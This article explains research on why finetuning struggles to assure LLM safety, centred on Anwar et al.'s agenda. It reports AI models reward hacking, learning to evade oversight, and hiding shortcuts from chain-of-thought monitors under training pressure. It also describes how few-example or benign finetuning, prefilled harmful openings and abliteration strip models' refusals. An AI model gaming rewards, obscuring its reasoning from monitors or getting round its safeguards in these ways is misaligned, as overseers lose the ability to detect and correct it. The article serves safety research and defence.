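# Anwar et al. on why finetuning struggles to assure the alignment and safety of language models

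## What Anwar et al. claim, and the limits of training on feedback

Finetuning means further training an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of data or feedback. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, depend on it more than on any other method to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as they intend. Researchers disagree about how far companies can rely on it.

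*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) contains one of the fullest statements of the doubts about finetuning. The 42-author research agenda first appeared in April 2024, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that September. It lists 18 "foundational" challenges and more than 200 research questions, each roughly the size of a graduate thesis. Section 3.2 covers finetuning, and its heading states the claim that "Finetuning Methods Struggle to Assure Alignment and Safety".

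Anwar and colleagues define assurance as any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned. That evidence can include test results, a scientific understanding of the system, explanations of its internal processing and the developer's working practices. They call a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, and safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm. They compare assuring a model to assuring the safety of bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors, which engineers could hardly do without understanding the physics. Even if a model refuses every harmful request in a test, its developer still needs grounds to expect it to refuse the harmful requests that nobody tried. Finetuning can therefore struggle to provide assurance even if finetuned models behave well nearly all the time.

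These definitions leave out intentional harm, yet the first evidence in Section 3.2 concerns attackers. Qi and colleagues, among others, showed in 2023 that a little further finetuning on adversarial examples can undo a model's safety training. This matters to the argument, whoever does the finetuning, because it reveals that the model still had the unwanted capabilities after its safety training.

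### From predicting text to refusing requests

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text from a very large collection. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers then finetune it. In instruction tuning, they train it on example requests paired with good answers. Safety finetuning is any finetuning meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

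Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break RLHF into three steps. First, the base model $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, produces examples $x_i$, and a human gives feedback $y_i$ on each. Typically an example is a pair of answers and the feedback is a choice between them. Second, developers train a reward model $\hat{r}_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$ of its own, to imitate those judgements. They look for the $\phi$ that makes this loss as small as possible:

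$$L(\phi) = \lambda_r(\phi) + \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in \mathcal{D}} \ell\big(y_i, \hat{r}_\phi(x_i)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of $n$ examples with their feedback, $\ell$ measures how badly the reward model's score fits the human's feedback on one example, and $\lambda_r$ is a regularisation term that discourages extreme or needlessly complicated solutions. When the human compares two answers, the gap between their scores usually determines the probability that the reward model assigns to the human preferring the first. The loss is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the answer the human chose.

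In the third step the language model, which in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning is the "policy", trains against the reward model. Its new parameters $\theta_{\text{new}}$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{r}_\phi(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_p(x, \theta, \theta_{\text{new}})\big], \qquad x \sim \pi_{\theta_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over outputs $x$ that the new model produces, and $\lambda_p$ is another regulariser, commonly a penalty for drifting too far from the base model. Without such a penalty, language models trained this way often produce nonsense that scores well.

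No human appears in the last formula. The model trains against $\hat{r}_\phi$, which stands in for people who saw $n$ examples.

### The five parts of Section 3.2

Anwar and colleagues divide their case against finetuning into five:

- Nobody knows how deeply finetuning changes a pretrained model, and several studies describe the change as a thin wrapper around capabilities from pretraining, a view close to what others call the superficial alignment hypothesis.
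- Finetuned behaviour carries over to new kinds of input in ways that developers cannot predict.
- Adversarial training, which means finetuning a model on attacks that have worked against it, may produce only superficial alignment.
- Developers lack reliable tools for changing one chosen piece of a model's knowledge or behaviour, and unlearning methods can fail to erase what they target.
- Safety finetuning can only act on capabilities that developers know about, and pretraining leaves a model with others.

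Eight research questions follow, numbered 77 to 84. A footnote refers readers to a paper by Casper and colleagues, published nine months earlier in July 2023, for a "complementary discussion" of RLHF. The two papers are not independent sources, because they share seven authors: Anwar, Casper, Peter Hase, Tomasz Korbak, David Krueger, Lauro Langosco and Javier Rando.

### What RLHF cannot fix

Casper and colleagues list 23 problems, grouped by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, the policy, or the joint training of the reward model and policy. They also mark each problem as tractable or fundamental. Tractable problems could be addressed by improving RLHF. For instance, better working conditions and quality checks would help reduce evaluators' careless mistakes. Overcoming fundamental problems would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. For example, people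 cannot properly judge work that is too hard for them, and collecting their judgements more carefully does not change that. In one experiment the paper cites, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Casper and colleagues mark four of the reward model's five problems as fundamental, compared with four of ten for human feedback and two of six for the policy.

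Two of the fundamental problems bear directly on whether finetuning can assure anything.

A reward model can learn the wrong scoring rule from correct labels, because many rules fit the same human judgements, even with unlimited data. Suppose evaluators prefer accurate answers, and the accurate answers they see also tend to be long. A reward model that scores length will fit the labels nearly as well as one that scores accuracy, and the loss above will barely differ between the two. The third step of RLHF then turns an error that looks harmless into a serious one, because it trains the policy to produce whatever scores highly. This can result in reward hacking, where the model collects reward by means its designers did not want. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which reward hacking became more likely as the agent's capabilities grew.

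The policy can also go wrong when every reward is correct. If the intended goal always coincides with something else during training, the model may learn to pursue that instead. Langosco, Krueger and others demonstrated this in 2022 with an agent trained on a platform game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It was still skilled at the game but pursued the wrong goal. This could not be detected from its training scores, because reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward.

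In an appendix, Casper and colleagues call both of these problems "marginal" cases of fundamental ones. Better sampling of situations can and should reduce them in practice. They still count as fundamental because no finite sample can represent an endless variety of inputs, and because people always use a model in a world that differs from the one it was trained in. Both reasons are true of every method that learns from examples. They show that RLHF cannot give a guarantee, but only experiments can determine how far any particular model falls short.

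In the same appendix, Casper and colleagues classify as tractable the vulnerability of policies to adversarial attacks, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). They hold that robust optimisation techniques can address it, though they add that certified robustness has not yet been achieved. None of their 23 problems covers an attacker who finetunes the finished model again, which is the problem Anwar and colleagues put first. The older paper therefore gives little support to the most striking evidence in Section 3.2, though it gives a good deal to the argument about generalisation.

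Casper and colleagues consider RLHF useful, with real advantages over hand-written goals. They recommend it as one layer in a "defense in depth", several safety measures that fail in different ways so that one catches what another misses. They worry about developers relying on it alone. They write that RLHF seems to improve a system's average behaviour, but that its effect on the worst case is unclear, and assurance is largely about the worst case.

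Their critique also covers only part of what developers do. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes the safety behaviour of Google's models to supervised finetuning (SFT), which is training on worked examples. SFT doesn't need a reward model to supply its targets, so it can avoid the problems with reward models, but the point about finite samples still applies.

### Generalisation that nobody can predict

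Anwar and colleagues note that developers finetune mostly on English text, and the results carry over to many other languages without further effort. But this generalization fails in places nobody had predicted. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 refused harmful requests in plain English but would respond to those written in base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. They also found that it behaved unsafely more often in languages with little text online. The model had learned to read these inputs during pretraining, but its safety finetuning had not covered them.

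If developers could predict where finetuning would carry over, they could test the gaps and fill them. The agenda's best evidence that they cannot is a controlled 2023 study by Clymer and colleagues on reward models built from language models. Across many shifts between training and test data, a reward model's accuracy on familiar data did not predict its accuracy on unfamiliar data. Adding a few training examples of the unfamiliar kind did not predict success either, though a sensible developer would try these two things first.

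The models in these studies are old now, and the particular gaps may have closed, but the effects of finetuning are still hard to predict. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that training models to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm raised their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight also raised the rate of cheating that required the model to evade oversight, from 23% to 50%. The tasks were synthetic and built alike, which must have helped the cheating spread. Even so, limiting the severity of harm in the training data did not limit it in the models' behaviour, and the cheating spread more in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

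Anwar et al. call for comprehensive benchmarks of how finetuning generalises (question 79 of their agenda) and for finetuning methods that generalise better, perhaps by using written critiques instead of bare scores (question 80). The underlying science is still at an early stage. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The paper, which has co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, says that qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion.

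### Training against known attacks

When someone finds a way to make a model misbehave, the standard response is to finetune the model on that failure. Deliberately searching for such failures is called red-teaming, and in 2024 people often did it by hand, so there were few examples. Anwar and colleagues argue that a model can fit a few examples by learning either the general rule or a spurious feature, which is something that happens to accompany the attacks in the training set. For example, if all the attacks are written as play scripts, refusing play scripts reduces the training loss as much as refusing harmful requests does. The spurious feature is often simpler, and training tends to find the simpler solution. They cite 2022 work in which adversarially trained models remained vulnerable to new attacks made by the same method as the old ones.

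Anwar et al. attribute the problem to finetuning rewarding the text a model produces without requiring its decisions to follow from a coherent procedure. Their inference that a simpler solution is more likely to be learned relies on research about machine learning in general, so they say only that output-based training "may" incentivise superficial alignment.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, extends this reasoning to agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. The agent earns reward for completing its mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose completion is worth 10 points, and breaking the rule raises the chance of completion from 40% to 90%. The monitor catches one violation in five and deducts 10 points. Obeying the rule then earns 4 points on average and breaking it earns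 7, so training favours an agent that treats the rule as an obstacle. Baum argues that separate alignment training may not fix this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to respect the rules in one and ignore them in the other. Because this is an analysis of incentives, it shows what training can favour but not how often that happens.

In Question 81, Anwar and colleagues ask how developers can ensure that finetuning on a small number of attacks generalises correctly. They suggest three remedies. Latent adversarial training attacks a model's internal states instead of its prompts. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt. Process supervision gives feedback on the steps of the model's reasoning, so that an answer is "right for the right reason". In 2024 they called research on consistency training "highly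 preliminary" and found that few had tried process supervision for safety.

Consistency training has progressed since Anwar et al. wrote. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) added text to prompts that should make no difference, such as a hint of the user's own opinion or a jailbreak wrapper. They then trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to behave as it had on the clean prompts. One method matched the model's outputs and the other its internal activations. Both reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, by about the same amount, but matching outputs worked better against jailbreaks. The targets come from the model's own answers, so the method needs no new human labels and avoids teaching outdated ones. However, it also reinforces any mistakes the model makes on the clean prompts.

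Question 81 is about whether this training generalises. The jailbreak experiment in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, each paired with a disguised version. It trained the model to refuse the disguised request as it refused the plain one, then tested it on 100 other requests in the same format. Success on this test means that the refusal carries over to new requests, but is little evidence that it carries over to a new style of disguise. Someone still has to list the differences between prompts that should not matter, and in 2023 few people would have thought to include base64. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds to the list attacks that use examples in the prompt to give the model a new persona, attacks that write the opening words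 of the model's answer, and long hostile conversations. It also adds two methods that match other internal quantities, including the model's attention weights.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in a chain of thought (CoT), which looks like the procedure that Anwar and colleagues wanted to target with process supervision. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that a second model reading this reasoning could detect reward hacking far better than one that saw only actions and outputs. The monitor could even be weaker than the model it monitored, as when GPT-4o monitored o3-mini. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward and optimised only lightly, the agents became more capable and better aligned.

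Google has since estimated what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, by analysing a training run it already had. The results appear in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Dragan, who also advised on the paper by Casper and colleagues, and Popa (2026) introduce the company's approach to safety and security for the model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During training, talk of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant after Google had taken the reasoning out of view, so the pressure on the reasoning is the likely cause.

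Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the training was working. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model. Cheng also points out that Gemini models have more control over what their reasoning shows than OpenAI's do, so the effect may differ in size in other model families. But the direction of the effect counts against this kind of process supervision, which assumes that the written steps are the ones the model actually uses. Training pressure on the written steps made that assumption less accurate.

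Redwood Research, a safety organisation, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic has more than once accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning. Anthropic's risk report relies little on readable reasoning, so the accidents do not weaken it much. Redwood is more concerned that outsiders and developers may mistake bad behaviour for an honest error because these models' reasoning is misleading. If developers also use that reasoning to begin training later models, those models could partly inherit its obfuscation.

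## Experiments that finetune a safety-trained model again

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how little further training it takes to reverse safety finetuning that has made a model refuse nearly every harmful request in a test. They used two leading models of the time. Outsiders could finetune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo only by uploading data to OpenAI, which ran the training. Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat was open-weight, so anyone could download its parameters and change them.

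They collected 330 harmful test requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. None of these requests appeared in the finetuning data. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

In that data, example $i$ has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user's message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. Finetuning looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ to the model's parameters $\theta$ that makes the $m$ target answers as probable as possible:

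$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta\big)$$

A developer can use the same formula to teach refusals. It has no term for preserving what earlier training achieved, so whoever supplies the examples decides which way the model moves. Qi and colleagues measured these harmfulness rates before and after:

| Finetuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after |
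|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary requests) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary requests) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. Finetuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service, and for Llama-2 it took five parameter updates. The companies had used thousands or millions of examples to make the models safe. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign that safety finetuning makes only superficial changes to a model.

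Ten examples cannot teach a model the content of harmful answers in 11 fields, so the experiment is good evidence for Anwar and colleagues' inference that the unwanted capabilities had survived safety training. But the evidence has a gap, because GPT-4 judged whether an answer broke the usage policy, which is easier to establish than whether the answer would have helped anyone do harm.

The experiment shows that a good test result applies to one set of parameters and may no longer hold after someone trains them further. It doesn't show that either model was unsafe as released. The rates for the unmodified models were 1.8% and 0.3%, and someone who can only type prompts cannot run this attack.

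### When nobody intends harm

Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday requests with helpful answers, which developers used to make models better at following instructions. Finetuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca for a single pass raised its harmfulness rate almost sixfold. The damage was much smaller than with harmful examples, but it matters because the person doing the training does not know it is happening. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that finetunes a model into a tutor for high-school students, trusts the original developer's safety work and runs no safety tests of its own. Screening the training data would not help this company, because the data contains nothing harmful.

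In both models, finetuning most consistently weakened refusals of requests involving malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Training with larger or noisier updates than the official guidelines recommend generally weakened safety further. Qi and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or training it to be helpful may conflict with its training to be harmless.

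Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) take the first view in *Unforgotten Safety*, and their results varied widely by task. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves and then finetuned it separately on three harmless tasks. The model gave harmful answers to 66.0% of harmful requests after finetuning on school mathematics, 46.4% after finetuning on writing Python code, and 6.2% after finetuning on sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

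### What a finetuning service can do about it

A company that keeps its model's parameters private controls how customers finetune the model, so it can add safeguards. The simplest is to mix in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. When Qi and colleagues finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, adding 100 safety examples reduced the resulting harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still more than ten times the rate before finetuning. When the finetuning data was the Alpaca dataset, adding 250 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and using 1,000 gave no further improvement (22.1%).

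Alssum and colleagues borrowed stronger methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another without losing the earlier ones. The most reliable was dark experience replay (DER). Before the customer's training begins, the provider stores a set $\mathcal{B}$ of harmful requests $x$ together with the raw output scores $z$ that the safe model gives for them. Training then minimises

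$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{user}}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert_2^2\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the customer's data $\mathcal{D}_{\text{user}}$. Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output scores, and the cross-entropy, CE, is large when the model gives the desired answer $y$ a low probability. The second term, which the formula above lacks, accounts for what the model learned before. It grows as the model's scores on the stored requests drift from the safe model's, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

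In their tests, after training on mathematics data that was 10% harmful, the harmfulness rate was 2.3% with DER and 76.7% without it. Mixing in safety examples, as Qi and colleagues had done, left the rate at 5.8%. When 30% of the data was harmful, the rate with DER was still only 4.8%. The model trained with DER solved slightly fewer mathematics problems, 20.8% instead of 22.4%. Needless refusals were a bigger drawback. The model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% without DER.

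Another of their methods, learning without forgetting, did nearly as well when a tenth of the data was harmful, with a rate of 2.7%, but the rate jumped to 55.6% at two-tenths. A provider who had tested the method only at the lower level would have had a false sense of security. DER might have the same problem at higher levels, since the researchers tested it only up to three-tenths. The models were also small and old (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B), and the safety training that DER preserved was the researchers' own, on 10,000 examples, which is much less than a commercial developer does. The results are a good reason for finetuning services to try these methods, but they don't show how well the methods would protect a current commercial model.

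### Open-weight models since 2025

None of these measures applies to someone who downloads a model and trains it on their own computers. For open-weight models, protection has to be built into the parameters from the start, or someone has to repair the model afterwards.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared six finetuning methods for both breaking and repairing the safety of four models from 2024. Google's Gemma 2 resisted every method but one, while Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 lost much of their safety after as few as 13 examples. So safety training can substantially affect how hard a model is to corrupt, though it made none of these models immune.

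Restoring a model's safety with further finetuning was harder than weakening it, and it worked only in part. The method that restored most of Llama 3.1's safety also made the model lose some general ability. In some cases, safety finetuning made a model less safe, including versions of Gemma 2 that had resisted the original attack. Anyone who hosts a modified model from an unknown source therefore can't assume that another round of safety finetuning will return it to its original state.

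In *TamperBench*, the broadest test so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including newer ones such as Alibaba's Qwen3 family from 2025. Eight of the nine were forms of finetuning, two of them benign. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that raised harmfulness most. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates answers from 0 to 1 by whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

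They also required that the model lose no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This addresses part of the gap in the 2023 experiment, because a model can stop refusing and become useless at the same time. Without the requirement, the attack that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful also cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. With the requirement, each of the 21 models still had at least one attack that raised its harmfulness score above 0.74. Benign finetuning again raised harmfulness with little loss of ability.

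After tampering, the models with substantial safety training were about as harmful as those without. In the Llama family, the safety-trained versions scored slightly higher than their base models, apparently because they write better answers. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) overstates the result a little when it describes these as 21 of the most popular open-weight models, whose built-in safeguards could all be defeated. Some of the 21 are base models, which have had no safety finetuning to defeat, and five are versions of a single Llama 3 model with experimental defences added. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering.

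None of the 21 models has more than about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models. As a first check of whether size helps, Hossain and colleagues tested two larger models outside that set and found that it didn't. After the same attack, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences that build tamper resistance into a model before release. Hossain and colleagues tested several, and none withstood full-strength attacks while keeping the model useful. The defence that lowered worst-case harmfulness most, by 0.12, had already reduced the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18%. Defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. In the best case, Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07.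 Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, whereas the best defences last only several hundred when somebody else attacks them.

Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the paper's senior authors, suggests in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that these weaknesses may not be unique to open models. TamperBench tested no closed models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was closed, and finetuning undid its safety training just as easily. Unlike with an open model, however, outsiders can't access a closed model's parameters directly. They can finetune it only through a service, whose provider can inspect the data, change the training, test the result and refuse to host it.

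### How much harm a model can do without its refusals

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) attacked it using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they point out that developers usually report how often the released version of a model refuses, although determined attackers will modify it. They therefore assumed an opponent with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

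After further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and performed as well as before on general benchmarks. The researchers then took on the harder task of training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They measured it against OpenAI's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3, its strong closed model, to be below that level.

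In biology, the finetuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's benchmarks and did worse on the rest, though it roughly matched o3 on a set of outside tests. In cybersecurity, the extra training made no clear difference. The model had never refused those tasks, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even this training had not brought the model to the High level in either field. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

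OpenAI thus assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals and argued that the model would still not be capable enough to be very dangerous, so its case for release did not depend on safety finetuning. That is a more honest basis for assurance than a refusal rate, but it depends on having found the most that the model could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have, since their training data was limited and their tools were simple. The model's biology results also improved partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it gained new skill, so this kind of experiment cannot by itself separate a capability that was hidden from one that the finetuning added.

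OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss also stops applying as models improve, as Wallace and colleagues expected it might. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic examined GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete cyber exploits without human help. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, so its judgement of the model's safeguards calls for some caution. But if the model has these abilities, Zhipu AI can't make the argument OpenAI made. Safety would then depend on the model's refusals, and no experiment since 2023 suggests that refusals are reliable enough for that.

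### Modified models in circulation

People outside research already remove safeguards on a large scale. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards. The figure counts uploads by the labels their creators chose, so it may include many versions of the same model and some models that still refuse. It also doesn't measure how many people use these models, or for what. "Abliterated" usually means that the creator removed the refusal mechanism by editing the parameters directly, without finetuning.

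Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or to generate malicious code, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for either. In October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had marketed it for offensive cyber operations. Other models with similar descriptions stayed up, and Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safety training and calls such training "censorship", told Stokel-Walker that the result is just "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone. Someone who downloads one of these models only needs to be able to run it, whereas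 Qi and colleagues' attacker had to be able to train one.

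## What safety finetuning changes inside a model

Further finetuning quickly undoes safety training, but this is only indirect evidence that the training changed little. Anwar and colleagues ask how much finetuning alters what a model learned in pretraining (question 77 of their agenda) and why it is hard to make models forget it (question 78). Answering either question requires examining the model's internals.

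*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known evidence that finetuning changes a model only superficially. Two of its authors, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and David Krueger, later co-wrote the agenda. The researchers pretrained a small language model on strings of letters, with tasks that included counting a's, b's or c's, and then finetuned it to count only b's. In some versions of the finetuning data, they planted a shortcut by giving each string exactly one more b than a. A model that could already count a's could then get the right answer by adding one.

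Models that had little pretraining on counting b learned the shortcut. They seemed to have lost the ability to count a, but when the finetuning had used small updates, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored it and made the models worse at counting b. Jain and colleagues call these neurons' effect a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of an intact capability.

They also trained the finetuned models to count a again. The skill returned within 100 to 1,000 training steps when pretraining had included plenty of b-counting. It took about 3,000 steps when pretraining had included very little, compared with 4,500 for a model learning to count a for the first time. The abstract's phrase "only a few gradient steps" therefore understates the training needed. The skill also returned most slowly in the case where removing neurons had revealed the wrapper.

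A test on simple English stories was closer to the setting of real language models. The researchers finetuned models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, one of the finetuned models wrote twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps, the finetuned model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%. The finetuned model had evidently kept some of its ability to write twists. But nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that they come from very few stories.

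### The first few tokens of an answer

In real chat models, much of the change is at the start of the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared these probabilities in safety-trained models and in the base models they came from. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at each position $k$ of an answer:

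$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of a harmful answer before position $k$, and the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and large if the safety-trained model gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

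The researchers paired the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 finetuning experiment with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. For both Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, the safety-trained model's predictions diverged from the base model's far more over the first few tokens of these answers than later on.

Changing only the start of a model's answers can be enough for it to pass a safety test. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When Qi and colleagues made the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Nobody had trained the base model to refuse, but it had learned from ordinary text that people who decline a request seldom go on to fulfil it. Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model gave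 a harmful answer 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ shows how a model can look safe while hardly changing. It is the probability of the first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor is 1, meaning the model would be certain to continue once started.

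RLHF does little to stop a model from continuing an answer that opens harmfully, because it scores answers the model produces. Once the model begins nearly every answer to a harmful request by refusing, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises the text that would follow one. Supervised finetuning on human-written answers has the same gap, because people don't naturally write examples that begin with bomb-making instructions and then decline to help.

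Shallow training also helps explain why adversarial finetuning works so fast. A safety-trained model gives the first tokens of a harmful answer very low probabilities, so during finetuning on such answers, those tokens produce the largest errors and corrections. When Qi and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the start of the answer.

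They then tested this explanation by changing the finetuning objective to keep the model's probabilities for the first five tokens of a response close to their original values, while constraining later tokens much less. With the same kind of harmful data, the final rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary finetuning. The model still learned harmless tasks such as summarising conversations almost as well. Like DER, the method protects only models that are finetuned through a provider's service.

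### Training that reaches deeper

Safety finetuning can affect more than the opening of an answer. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further training that included 256 harmful requests, with target answers that often began harmfully and then switched to a refusal. This reduced the success rate of a five-token harmful opening from 42.1% to 2.8%, and of a 40-token one from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model also became less likely to lose its safety in benign finetuning, but adversarial finetuning could still make it unsafe. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that the protection weakens as the harmful answer gets longer, with models trained in this way refusing only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens.

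Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, got a deeper effect without writing such artificial examples. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, but they changed the order of the pairs, moving from easy to hard in three stages. A pair counted as easy if the model's answer before DPO was already much closer to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. In each stage, they measured changes relative to the model from the previous stage.

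To measure depth, they calculated how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 9.0 with the ordered pairs and 3.3 with ordinary DPO. On three outside sets of harmful requests, the average harmfulness rate fell from 23.5% to 9.9%. Attacks that supplied a harmful opening also worked less often; against Qwen3-8B, their success rate fell from 60.0% to 23.5%.

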